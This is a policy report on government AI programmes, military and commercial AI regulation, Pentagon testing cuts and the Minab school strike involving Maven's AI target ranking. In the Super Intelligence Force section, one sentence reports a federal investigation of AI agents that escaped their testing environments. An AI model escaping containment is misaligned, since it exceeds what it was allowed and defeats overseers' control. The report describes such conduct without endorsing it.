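The mission's main product is meant to be a shared platform, which the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes as a system connecting supercomputers, laboratory facilities, AI systems and scientific data. Some of the work is routine data preparation. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, says that putting a dataset on a website doesn't make it ready for AI, and teams at the national laboratories have had to bring hundreds of datasets up to a common standard.

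By October 2026 the Department of Energy had chosen 297 projects. It announced $159 million for 12 that had reached a second phase, about $13 million each, in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One team will build a digital copy of an experimental fusion device to simulate changes before making them. Another will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold and use it to train AI for designing crops and microbes. Other teams are working on geothermal reservoirs, enzymes and chips that survive radiation. The "Super Intelligence" in the title just means AI, which the projects apply to particular scientific problems.

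The larger sums come from about 15 federal agencies, which have committed more than $5 billion, and from companies, which have committed another $2.5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The companies' commitments have grown quickly from the just over $800 million announced in July, but they include computing time and access to models as well as money. An agency's commitment may not be new money. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, notes reports that Gil's office was diverting research funds to Genesis, which Gil disputes.

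Both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. Senate appropriators have instead proposed up to $467.8 million for Genesis work across three existing offices. Congress has not agreed on a final bill, so the department is operating at the previous year's funding levels under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December. Gil told FedScoop that the mission is "limited by funding".

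Even the rejected $1.2 billion was only 1% of what the US would spend today if it matched the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. The mission also lacks the bomb project's single goal and secrecy. About 70 organisations belong to its consortium, and Gil says the mission needs Congress to make the project its own. Like the wartime effort, it brings together government laboratories, universities and companies, but the companies bring their own models. In August the department invited applications to a Genesis Open Models Initiative, so it may want to sponsor some models itself.

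### The Super Intelligence Force

In early October 2026, Trump named four people to lead a new Super Intelligence Force: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael of the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, the head of federal personnel. They report to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

Trump's Super Intelligence Force will coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. It has no statutory authority or budget, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), but its leaders have powers of their own. Ferguson's commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that escaped their testing environments, and Michael has a large say in what the Pentagon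 buys.

The leaders hold those powers through their existing jobs, and none of them can order a company to train a particular model. Groves had a budget, a construction workforce and priority for scarce materials within months of taking over. To give the force anything similar, Trump would have to delegate powers he already has, such as those in the Defense Production Act, and Congress would have to provide money.

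### Europe, Britain and China

Outside the United States, the available figures mostly describe all defence spending or all investment in defence technology. The European Union's members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly twice as much as a decade earlier. Bego reports that a growing share goes to new technologies, including AI. But the total also includes salaries, barracks and tanks, so it is a very loose upper limit on military AI spending.

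Private investment is a better guide to where companies are growing, although the figures depend heavily on what one counts. In the first ten months of 2025, defence startups in the United States and Europe raised about $7.7 billion from venture capital funds, more than twice the total for 2024. Overall private investment in defence that year exceeded $48 billion. According to Bego, investment in defence technology is still about three times as high in the United States as in NATO's European members combined. Investment is growing faster in Europe by some measures, but from a much lower base. Venture investment in dual-use AI in the EU rose by around 80% in a year.

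European governments have mostly tried to make it easier for companies to sell to them. Britain has merged several funds into a new body, UK Defence Innovation, and NATO runs an investment fund and a programme for startups. The best-known beneficiaries, such as Germany's Helsing and Portugal's Tekever, make military systems and aren't trying to build the most capable general-purpose model. South Korea's government similarly works closely with large industrial groups to produce weapons for its own forces and for export.

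Ukraine has gone furthest in using AI in battle, but people still fly most of its drones, so the word "autonomous" can mislead. Bego describes AI that mainly helps pilots lock on to a target and get past Russian jamming. Ukraine's advantage is that its engineers can test a change at the front and revise it quickly, which takes far less money than a frontier data centre.

Neither Britain nor China has a public total for military AI that is comparable with the Pentagon's request. The gap is especially serious for China because it and the United States account for the largest shares of the world's investment in defence technology, and Beijing regards new domestic technology companies as vital to putting AI into its armed forces. But banks and armies can use the same chips and models, so even a complete list of Chinese AI purchases wouldn't show how much was military. A precise figure for Chinese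 military AI is therefore suspect unless its source explains clearly what it includes.

### Customer or builder?

The government doesn't direct the development of a frontier model in any of these programmes. The Pentagon's contracts and GenAI.mil make it a customer. The command and Project Meridian concern the use of technology and plans for future weapons. The Genesis Mission directs scientific research, but it relies on companies for much of its computing and access to models. The Super Intelligence Force coordinates people but can't give them orders.

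The AI Arsenal comes closest to an exception, because it would give the government enough computers to train a frontier model. Berg and Ho's method gives a rough idea of how large a model. Suppose the Pentagon spent the whole $46 billion at 2027 prices, with four-fifths going to hardware, and ran all the chips together for 100 days:

0.8 × 1.3² × $46 billion × (2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar) × (100 × 24 × 3,600 seconds) × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP

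That is more than 20 times the compute used to train Grok 3, the largest run Berg and Ho knew of in mid-2025. The real figure would be lower, because the Pentagon wants to spread its machines over regional centres and portable units, and most would be running models for daily work. The $46 billion is slightly less than OpenAI alone expected to spend on compute in 2026, and OpenAI already has the researchers. In the public budget documents, the Pentagon describes the Arsenal as infrastructure for its own missions and doesn't mention building AGI.

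A secret project is possible, but the parts of the budget where one might be expected contain little money for it. The classified $2.4 billion for AI-enabled deterrence is about a twentieth of OpenAI's compute budget. A Chinese project is harder to rule out, although Beijing is known for steering its AI companies rather than building models itself.

The American government nevertheless talks as if it were in a race. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for a slowdown by saying "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". So far, the government has competed mainly by buying commercial models and deploying them across its forces. That would change if it trained its own frontier model on the AI Arsenal, but Congress would first have to fund the computers.

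## Which rules bind commercial AI, and which bind military AI?

Broadly, the United States regulates commercial AI lightly, but the European Union does not. Governments fund military AI heavily. Armed forces do have rules that apply to it, although people who worry about military AI often say that it is hardly governed. Some of these rules are older and stricter than any that apply to a chatbot company, but most concern weapons, which are only part of military AI, and the public can't read all of them.

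### Europe's military exemption

The best-known military exemption in AI law is in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that are sold, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by an army or a private contractor. The exemption also covers a system that stays outside the EU while its output goes to a European defence ministry.

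The word "exclusively" refers to the purpose, not to how the system works or who built it. Recital 24, one of the explanatory passages that guide courts in reading the Act, sets out what happens when purposes mix. Take a program that recognises vehicles in aerial photographs:

| Situation | Does the Act apply? | Who has to comply? |
|---|---|---|
| The maker sells it only to armed forces | No | Nobody |
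| The maker sells it to an army and a police force | Yes, but not to the army's military use | The maker |
| The maker built it for traffic planners and an army adopts it | Not to the army's use | The maker, for the civilian product |
| An army lends its own version to a rescue agency during a flood | Yes, for the civilian use | The rescue agency |

The EU's AI Act counts police work as civilian. In Besliu (2026), *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*, Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify says that even brief civilian use brings a military system under the Act, though a regulator would have to learn of that use before enforcing the Act.

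The exemption covers AI systems built for or used by the military, so makers of general-purpose models have little scope to use it. A company that offers a frontier model to everyone keeps its duties as a model maker even if a defence ministry is one of its customers, because it isn't supplying the model exclusively to armies.

The recital gives two reasons for the exemption: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and international law is a more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. European lawmakers therefore left military AI to national governments and the law of armed conflict, without deciding that it needed no rules. Gambula similarly says that procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory" for defence systems. The EU also restricts its own funding for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further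 human action once switched on. The 2021 regulation that set up the European Defence Fund bars grants for lethal autonomous weapons that don't allow meaningful human control over strikes on people, with an exception for defensive systems, but member states can still pay for such weapons themselves.

The Council of Europe, a separate organisation of 46 countries, excludes national defence entirely from its 2024 convention on AI, human rights and democracy, because its founding statute of 1949 keeps defence out of its work. Governments also don't have to apply the convention to national security, but they must still respect international law, including human rights law, and their own democratic institutions.

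### What the AI Act requires now

Many of the Act's duties have not started. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk uses, according to The National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The main dates are now:

| Duty | Starts |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases | 2 February 2025 |
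| Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data for general-purpose models, with risk assessment, incident reports and security measures for the most capable | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on apps that make fake nude images of real people | 2 December 2026 |
| Risk management, data quality and human oversight in high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | 2 December 2027 |
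| The same duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Act presumes that a model belongs to the most capable group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a level GPT-4 had already passed. A developer that breaks the rules for general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is substantial regulation, although the European Commission has been able to impose those fines for only four months.

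The postponement also weakens the rule about military systems that move into civilian use. If a police force borrowed an army's recognition program today, the Act's bans would apply immediately, but the police would not have to meet its high-risk standards for another year.

### American companies: state laws and a voluntary test

The United States has no comparable federal law. Companies must obey general laws, such as those on fraud, consumer protection and copyright, but Congress hasn't required them to test frontier models or get permission to release them. Some states have gone further. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which would include Grok 3 but not GPT-4. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, with penalties of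 up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law.

California's law also has a small military exemption, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. A developer must plan for a criminal using its model to build a biological weapon, but not for the Pentagon's lawful uses of the model.

The Trump administration has tried several times to override state AI laws. The Senate blocked one attempt in July 2025, and MeriTalk reported in December that negotiators had left another out of the annual defence policy bill, despite Trump's support. Trump then issued an executive order, which Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* links to his later order on frontier models. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, but his administration can challenge it in court. The law firm Pillsbury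 notes that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit over a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. It also notes that a bipartisan draft bill of June 2026 would temporarily override some state laws. Developers therefore have to comply with California's law while the federal government looks for ways to remove laws like it.

For its own part, the federal government has chosen voluntary testing. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to agree a framework with developers. It works in stages:

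1. Officials maintain a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses it to decide which are "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it.
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, which might include operators of critical infrastructure.

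The order rules out compulsory licensing, so a developer can refuse to take part. The test concerns cyberattacks rather than, say, biological weapons or loss of control. In August, the administration narrowed the accord further by telling companies that it would not cover models with downloadable weights. Critics called that a gap, but Burak Oktenli defends the decision in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that users can alter a downloadable model in thousands of ways, so a test of the original would soon be out of date. That is a good reason not to treat the test as a guarantee, but a weaker reason to skip it, because the government would still learn what the original could do before anyone could download it.

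The accord also mixes civilian and military oversight, because the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, decides which commercial models deserve special attention. The threshold it uses is secret, which is unusual for a rule about products that companies sell to the public.

Most other countries also rely on guidance. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules in force or under discussion in 19 countries and the EU as of 30 July 2026. It excludes the United States and China because both host frontier developers. Sixteen of the 20 jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses and reporting serious incidents. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required model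 developers to have their models evaluated.

### The law that already covers weapons

The law of armed conflict binds armed forces whether or not they use AI. Attackers must distinguish soldiers and military objects from civilians and civilian objects. They may not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Commanders remain responsible for these judgements when software helps them.

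In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit* (2026) summarises an investigation by The New York Times, which found that operators had steered the drone towards the station and that its software had then picked the target, probably propane tanks. The wreckage included a type of Nvidia computer that anyone can buy. As with a piloted aircraft, the legal questions are whether the tanks were a military objective and whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive. Investigators don't need a new treaty to ask these questions, but they may find it harder to establish what the operators expected the software to do.

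Governments are also supposed to check weapons before using them. More than 170 states have joined the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 requires each of them to determine whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy. On paper, then, more countries require reviews of new weapons before use than require evaluations of new AI models before release.

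These reviews have limits. Lawyers review a weapon for the uses its makers intend, but an AI model can behave differently after an update or in unfamiliar surroundings. Reviews can also be very quick. For defences against drones, the Pentagon asks lawyers to finish generally within ten days of receiving the information they need, according to a memo in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Ten days may be enough to review a net that catches drones, but it is a short time to review software whose mistakes appear only in extensive testing. Governments also rarely publish the results of their reviews.

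### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's most important rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. When the first version came out, the Federation of American Scientists reported that it aimed to reduce the chance of failures that lead to "unintended engagements", including failures caused by bad code, jamming and human error.

The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that this doesn't require anyone to control the weapon by hand. A person might study the area, decide to launch the weapon and then leave it to find its own targets.

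Under the 2023 version, a new autonomous weapon normally needs two rounds of approval. Before formal development, the Pentagon's policy chief, its research chief and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before the weapon goes into use, they review it again, with the acquisition chief in place of the research chief. Some weapons are exempt, including defences that shoot down incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the reviews for "urgent military need".

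A company releasing a frontier model in the United States faces no federal requirement as demanding as this one. But NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the directive doesn't set specific testing protocols for AI. The directive also covers only weapons, not military AI in general. A program that ranks possible targets for an officer to approve isn't an autonomous weapon, even if the officer accepts nearly every suggestion. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would close the largest gap in the directive, but it would also bring much ordinary software under senior review, and officials might respond by approving more of it with little scrutiny.

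Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September 2026, and it isn't publicly clear whether the Pentagon met that deadline.

### What presidents and Congress have added

The order to update the directive came in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June 2026, which now sets policy for AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies. It replaced President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and its accompanying guidance. That guidance had forbidden certain uses of AI, including removing people from decisions about launching nuclear weapons.

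NSPM-11 directs agencies to adopt commercial models quickly, but also to test them and ensure they are reliable and controllable. It forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders accountable for protecting civil liberties. It also requires a governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memo merely "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. This criticism is fair about the public text, which repeats existing legal duties and replaces Biden's specific prohibitions with general ones. The annex might contain stricter or looser limits.

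The memo also relies on a different dividing line from Europe's. The European exemption depends on what the AI is used for, while the American one depends mainly on which computer system the AI belongs to. American rules for the government's civilian use of AI do not apply to "national security systems". According to the House Republican Policy Committee's summary, the legal definition covers government information systems used for intelligence, military command or codebreaking, as well as equipment integral to a weapon. Under NSPM-11, officials should keep the two sets of American rules as consistent as they can, "to the extent appropriate".

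Congress has mostly asked for information. Its main instrument is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a defence policy law that it passes every year. According to Basumallik and colleagues, earlier versions required the Pentagon to explain any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and to report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. The fiscal 2026 act added three notable duties:

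- **Waivers.** The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives the directive. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though a classified annex may accompany it.
- **Assessments.** A Pentagon team must write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027 and use it on major systems by January 2028.
- **Planning for AGI.** A committee of senior officials must report by 31 January 2027 on how the Pentagon should adopt and control advanced AI, including AGI. The committee has no budget or staff of its own.

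The second duty exempts systems with fewer than 500 users a year and systems still in research. It covers GenAI.mil, which has two million weekly users. A secret model that helps 50 analysts choose targets would be exempt, although its mistakes could be far more serious than an error in a memo. Lawfare reports that the same act requires the intelligence agencies to track the safety and lawfulness of their AI and to set testing standards based on risk.

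The Senate Armed Services Committee wants to turn more of the Pentagon's policy into law. Its draft for fiscal 2027, described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would write the directive's review process into statute. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop autonomous weapons, and the weapons would have to record how they selected their targets. The draft would forbid using AI in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, though not in choosing nuclear targets. It would also create a record of failures and near misses. Schwab and colleagues cite research finding no duty to report near misses in either California's law or the EU's AI Act, so on near misses the draft would require more of the military than those laws require of companies.

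The draft isn't law. In mid-November, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final act, whose future was uncertain. Until the act passes, the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without a vote, as long as it explains the change afterwards.

### International talks and China

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. The agreement creates no new limits for now. Experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year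 path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Decisions under the convention need consensus, so either country could block a treaty.

An earlier American initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, covers more than weapons. Its ten measures include legal reviews, according to Defense and Munitions. But War on the Rocks says the declaration is not legally binding, so a government can ignore its commitments under it without breaking the law.

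China's binding rules for commercial AI require companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to assess its security and register their models or algorithms. The state also expects these companies to control what their models produce. China's Data Security Law leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Much less is public about the rules for Chinese military AI. At the UN, China has supported a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but few real weapons would qualify under its narrow definition, which requires, for instance, that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* describes a dialogue in which experts from both countries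 have met unofficially since 2019.

| | Commercial AI | Military AI |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Binding duties for model makers and bans on some practices, with high-risk duties from December 2027 | Outside the AI Act, but subject to national rules, the law of armed conflict and conditions on EU defence grants |
| United States | State laws, general federal laws and a voluntary federal test | The law of armed conflict, Directive 3000.09, NSPM-11 and reports to Congress |
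| China | Binding rules for services offered to the public | The law of armed conflict, with few published rules specific to AI |
| International agreements | The Council of Europe's convention | The law of armed conflict, a nonbinding declaration and talks on autonomous weapons |

### No rule, a secret rule or an unenforced rule

The right-hand column might look sparse or weak because governments haven't made rules, haven't published them, or have made rules that have little effect. Each problem needs a different remedy, but critics of military AI often treat them as one.

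Software that recommends targets is the best American example of a gap in the rules. Some general duties apply to it, but the directive doesn't require senior officials to review it, and the Pentagon's standard method for assessing AI models isn't due until June 2027. Congress or the Pentagon would have to write a new rule to close the gap.

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine is closer to a secret rule. It isn't classified, but the only version available to the public dates from 2018. Officials approved a newer version in April 2026 without announcing it, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The newer version describes a future move from systems in which a person starts an action to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-assisted decisions but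 doesn't provide them. The remedy here is to publish the doctrine, or at least to let inspectors with the right clearance read it.

The Pentagon has principles for responsible AI, but officials don't always follow them, and adding more wouldn't help much. A 2021 memo lists six, including continuous monitoring. Congressional auditors surveyed officials on ten AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the principles, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor their project after deployment.

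AI laws often exempt defence and national security, and many of the rules that apply instead are unpublished. A researcher who finds no rules therefore often can't tell whether any exist, which is why Schwab and colleagues left both fields out of their study. Any count of military AI rules would be incomplete by an unknown amount. Public evidence also can't fully support either the claim that military AI is "hardly governed" or a defence ministry's assurance that its rules are adequate.

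Some military rules could be public without helping an enemy, because the Pentagon already publishes comparable ones. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, in force since 8 September 2026, that requires programmers to treat AI-written code as unverified, test it as rigorously as human work and record which models they used. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. The Pentagon's public documents contain more exact rules for checking a program written by AI than for checking an AI model that recommends whom to attack.

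## Who checks military AI in practice?

The Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, avoids the senior review of autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. Officials say people make the final decision on every strike, so Maven doesn't count as an autonomous weapon. Pentagon investigators have examined its part in the bombing of a school.

The data company Palantir makes Maven under a $1.3 billion contract. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) describes how Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen, sorts possible targets and recommends weapons. In March 2026, Maven was using Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft a legal justification for each strike.

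Several groups of people can check a system like this between its purchase and a missile launch, or afterwards:

| Who | What they see | What they can order | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting officers | The price and terms | Can refuse to sign, or require tests | Contract notices |
| Operational testers | Test plans and results | Can reject a major programme's test plan, but can't cancel the programme | An annual report, now behind a Pentagon login |
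| Military lawyers | A new weapon, or a proposed strike | Usually give advice | Almost nothing |
| Senior reviewers | Autonomous weapons only | Can block development or use | Very little |
| Commanders | The target and the intelligence behind it | Can reject any target | Little without the Pentagon's agreement |
| Inspector general | Internal files, including secret ones | Can only recommend changes | Reports with secret parts removed |
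| GAO, Congress's auditor | Files and interviews | Can only recommend changes | Public reports |
| Congressional committees | Reports, briefings and secret annexes | Can write laws and refuse money, if enough members agree | Hearings and reports |

Commanders and Congress have the most power to stop Maven. But commanders look at particular targets rather than the software as a whole, and Congress often learns of a problem only after something has gone wrong.

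### Buying and testing

Contracting officers can settle in advance who is responsible for mistakes. The government is primarily responsible for the quality of the information that goes into Maven, according to two people familiar with the contracts cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

In November 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that contracting officers report to new executives who each run a group of related programmes. Mondaq's *Secretary Hegseth Issues Directives To Transform Acquisition Process And Defense Industrial Base* describes a system meant to reward timely delivery and penalise delays. An officer who wants another month of testing therefore has to persuade an executive who has an incentive to refuse.

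The Pentagon's operational test office checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions before troops receive them. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in May 2025 Hegseth cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days. By January 2026 the number of posts had risen to 45.

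Reports of the size of the cut vary. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) puts it at 74% of the staff and nearly 80% of the budget. A defence official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025) put the staff cut at just over 50%, apparently counting the 94 people then working at the office, including military staff, rather than authorised posts.

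The office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them. But the remaining staff told GAO they had too many programmes, or programmes they lacked the expertise to judge. Hegseth's reorganisation also eliminated the directorate that handled emerging technologies, even though the Pentagon was rushing to buy AI.

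In February 2026 the Pentagon's test office was overseeing 15 of the roughly 110 programmes in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track for new weapons. Staff feared that the armed services would use the track to avoid required tests. GAO identified a risk, but no confirmed case of a faulty weapon reaching troops because of the cuts. The lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring, because an office that oversees fewer tests will also find fewer faults.

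Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes a Barrier Removal Board in the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026. The board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The "blockers" it is supposed to remove include rules on testing, certification and permission to run software on military networks. The strategy also tells officials to have the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them for military work.

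The board can't waive the assessment method that Congress has ordered for 2027, because the law requires it. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI and Directive 3000.09 lack that protection because they are policy, although the Pentagon would have to tell Congress if it waived the directive. *Governance as a "Blocker"*, a law article on the strategy, objects that the strategy turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception.

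### Why the Pentagon wants fewer checks

Hegseth mainly argues that delay is also dangerous. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. That means accepting more failed purchases so that troops don't face an enemy with newer weapons. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he wants the department to treat obstacles to testing and contracting as operational risks rather than bureaucratic inconveniences. He also cites Ukraine, where forces must adapt their systems quickly as battlefield conditions change.

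This argument works well for cheap drones but less well for targeting software. When a drone fails, people usually see it, and its makers can fix the next batch. But a missile can hit exactly where the software recommended, and nobody may notice for some time that it was the wrong place. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, adds in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026) that people outside the military suffer much of the harm from its mistakes, whereas companies risk lawsuits and lost customers when their AI fails.

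Hegseth also cut the test office to save money. He called some of its work redundant and estimated that the changes would save more than $300 million a year, about 0.02% of the $1.5 trillion the Pentagon has requested for 2027.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command has revived the dispute. Hegseth wants to test its weapons in exercises and, when possible, in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). In Turse (2026), *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future*, critics warn of waste and fraud, and Gabe Murphy of the watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense says the command's purpose is to cut out oversight.

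Congress still has some control over the command. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command himself and notify Congress within 60 days, but the Senate has to confirm its commander. (Project Agincourt is the one-year effort to prepare for the command.) Hegseth wants the command to have its own budget and buying powers, like those of Special Operations Command, which may require legislation. A Senate draft would create a similar command with narrower buying powers but let it run its own operational tests. Because that command would buy, use and test the same weapons, an independent office would need to check its results, and that office has lost most of its posts.

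The closest thing to an official answer is a 19 October letter from Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead Project Agincourt. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes their promise that "evidence will decide outcomes" and that competitions, exercises and combat will determine which systems survive. They also promise "strict stewardship" of public money. These standards are reasonable, but West and Strasiser would be applying them themselves.

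Their letter concerns a different project from Meridian, the study that Turse says creates innumerable conflicts of interest. Meridian's leaders can only recommend what the Pentagon should buy, but a recommendation for cheap autonomous aircraft, for example, could be worth a great deal to Palmer Luckey's weapons company even if it named no supplier. Turse reports that Hegseth's memo authorising the study is four paragraphs long and contains little beyond the need to dominate new kinds of warfare.

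### Lawyers and commanders

Lawyers review new weapons before the armed forces use them, but Maven only recommends targets, so the most important legal check comes when a lawyer reviews a proposed target and advises the commander whether a strike would be lawful. If the software has already drafted a justification, the lawyer may end up editing it instead of starting from the evidence. Hegseth has also removed the most senior military lawyers. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes a resolution to impeach Hegseth in which Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, cites their removal.

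The commander makes the decision, and under Pentagon doctrine may first order "target vetting", in which officials re-examine the intelligence, including any new images and any disagreement about what the target is. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that vetting is optional, although a former senior intelligence official called skipping it on the first day of a war "unthinkable".

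Specialist teams used to help commanders foresee harm to civilians. Hegseth cut several of these teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people in total. The team at Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, went from ten people to one.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Commercial satellite images show that walls separated the school from the compound by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings.

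An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official targeting database. That database dates from the 1980s and often depends on people entering information by hand. GAO warned in 2020 that the database had "long-standing deficiencies", and the Pentagon was still using it six years later.

People involved in the Pentagon's investigation said the outdated record was entered into Maven, which then listed the site as a recommended target for the first day. Staff had needed hours to prepare target lists in earlier conflicts, but Maven cut much of that work to minutes. Centcom vetted targets before the war, but the school stayed on the list, and nobody from the civilian-harm teams reviewed it.

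The Pentagon hasn't released its findings, so most of what the public knows about AI's role comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg:

| Claim | Evidence | How firm is it? |
|---|---|---|
| The military used AI to prepare strikes on Iran | Centcom's commander said so publicly | Established |
| Maven recommended the school site as a target | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation | Reported, but not officially confirmed |
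| Staff relied on Maven to catch outdated intelligence | The same officials, who couldn't explain why staff expected this | Reported, but not officially confirmed |
| Claude ranked the school as a target | Claude ranked targets in Maven, but no public evidence concerns this one | Unknown |
| Maven malfunctioned | Palantir says there is no evidence of this | Unsupported |
| AI decided on the attack by itself | None, and Centcom says people make the final decisions | Unsupported |

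The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* likewise finds no evidence in the published accounts that AI independently chose the school. Former military officials have blamed people and outdated data. They are probably right about where the error began, but if the anonymous accounts are accurate, AI also made people less likely to catch it, because staff trusted Maven to do a check that Palantir says it was never responsible for.

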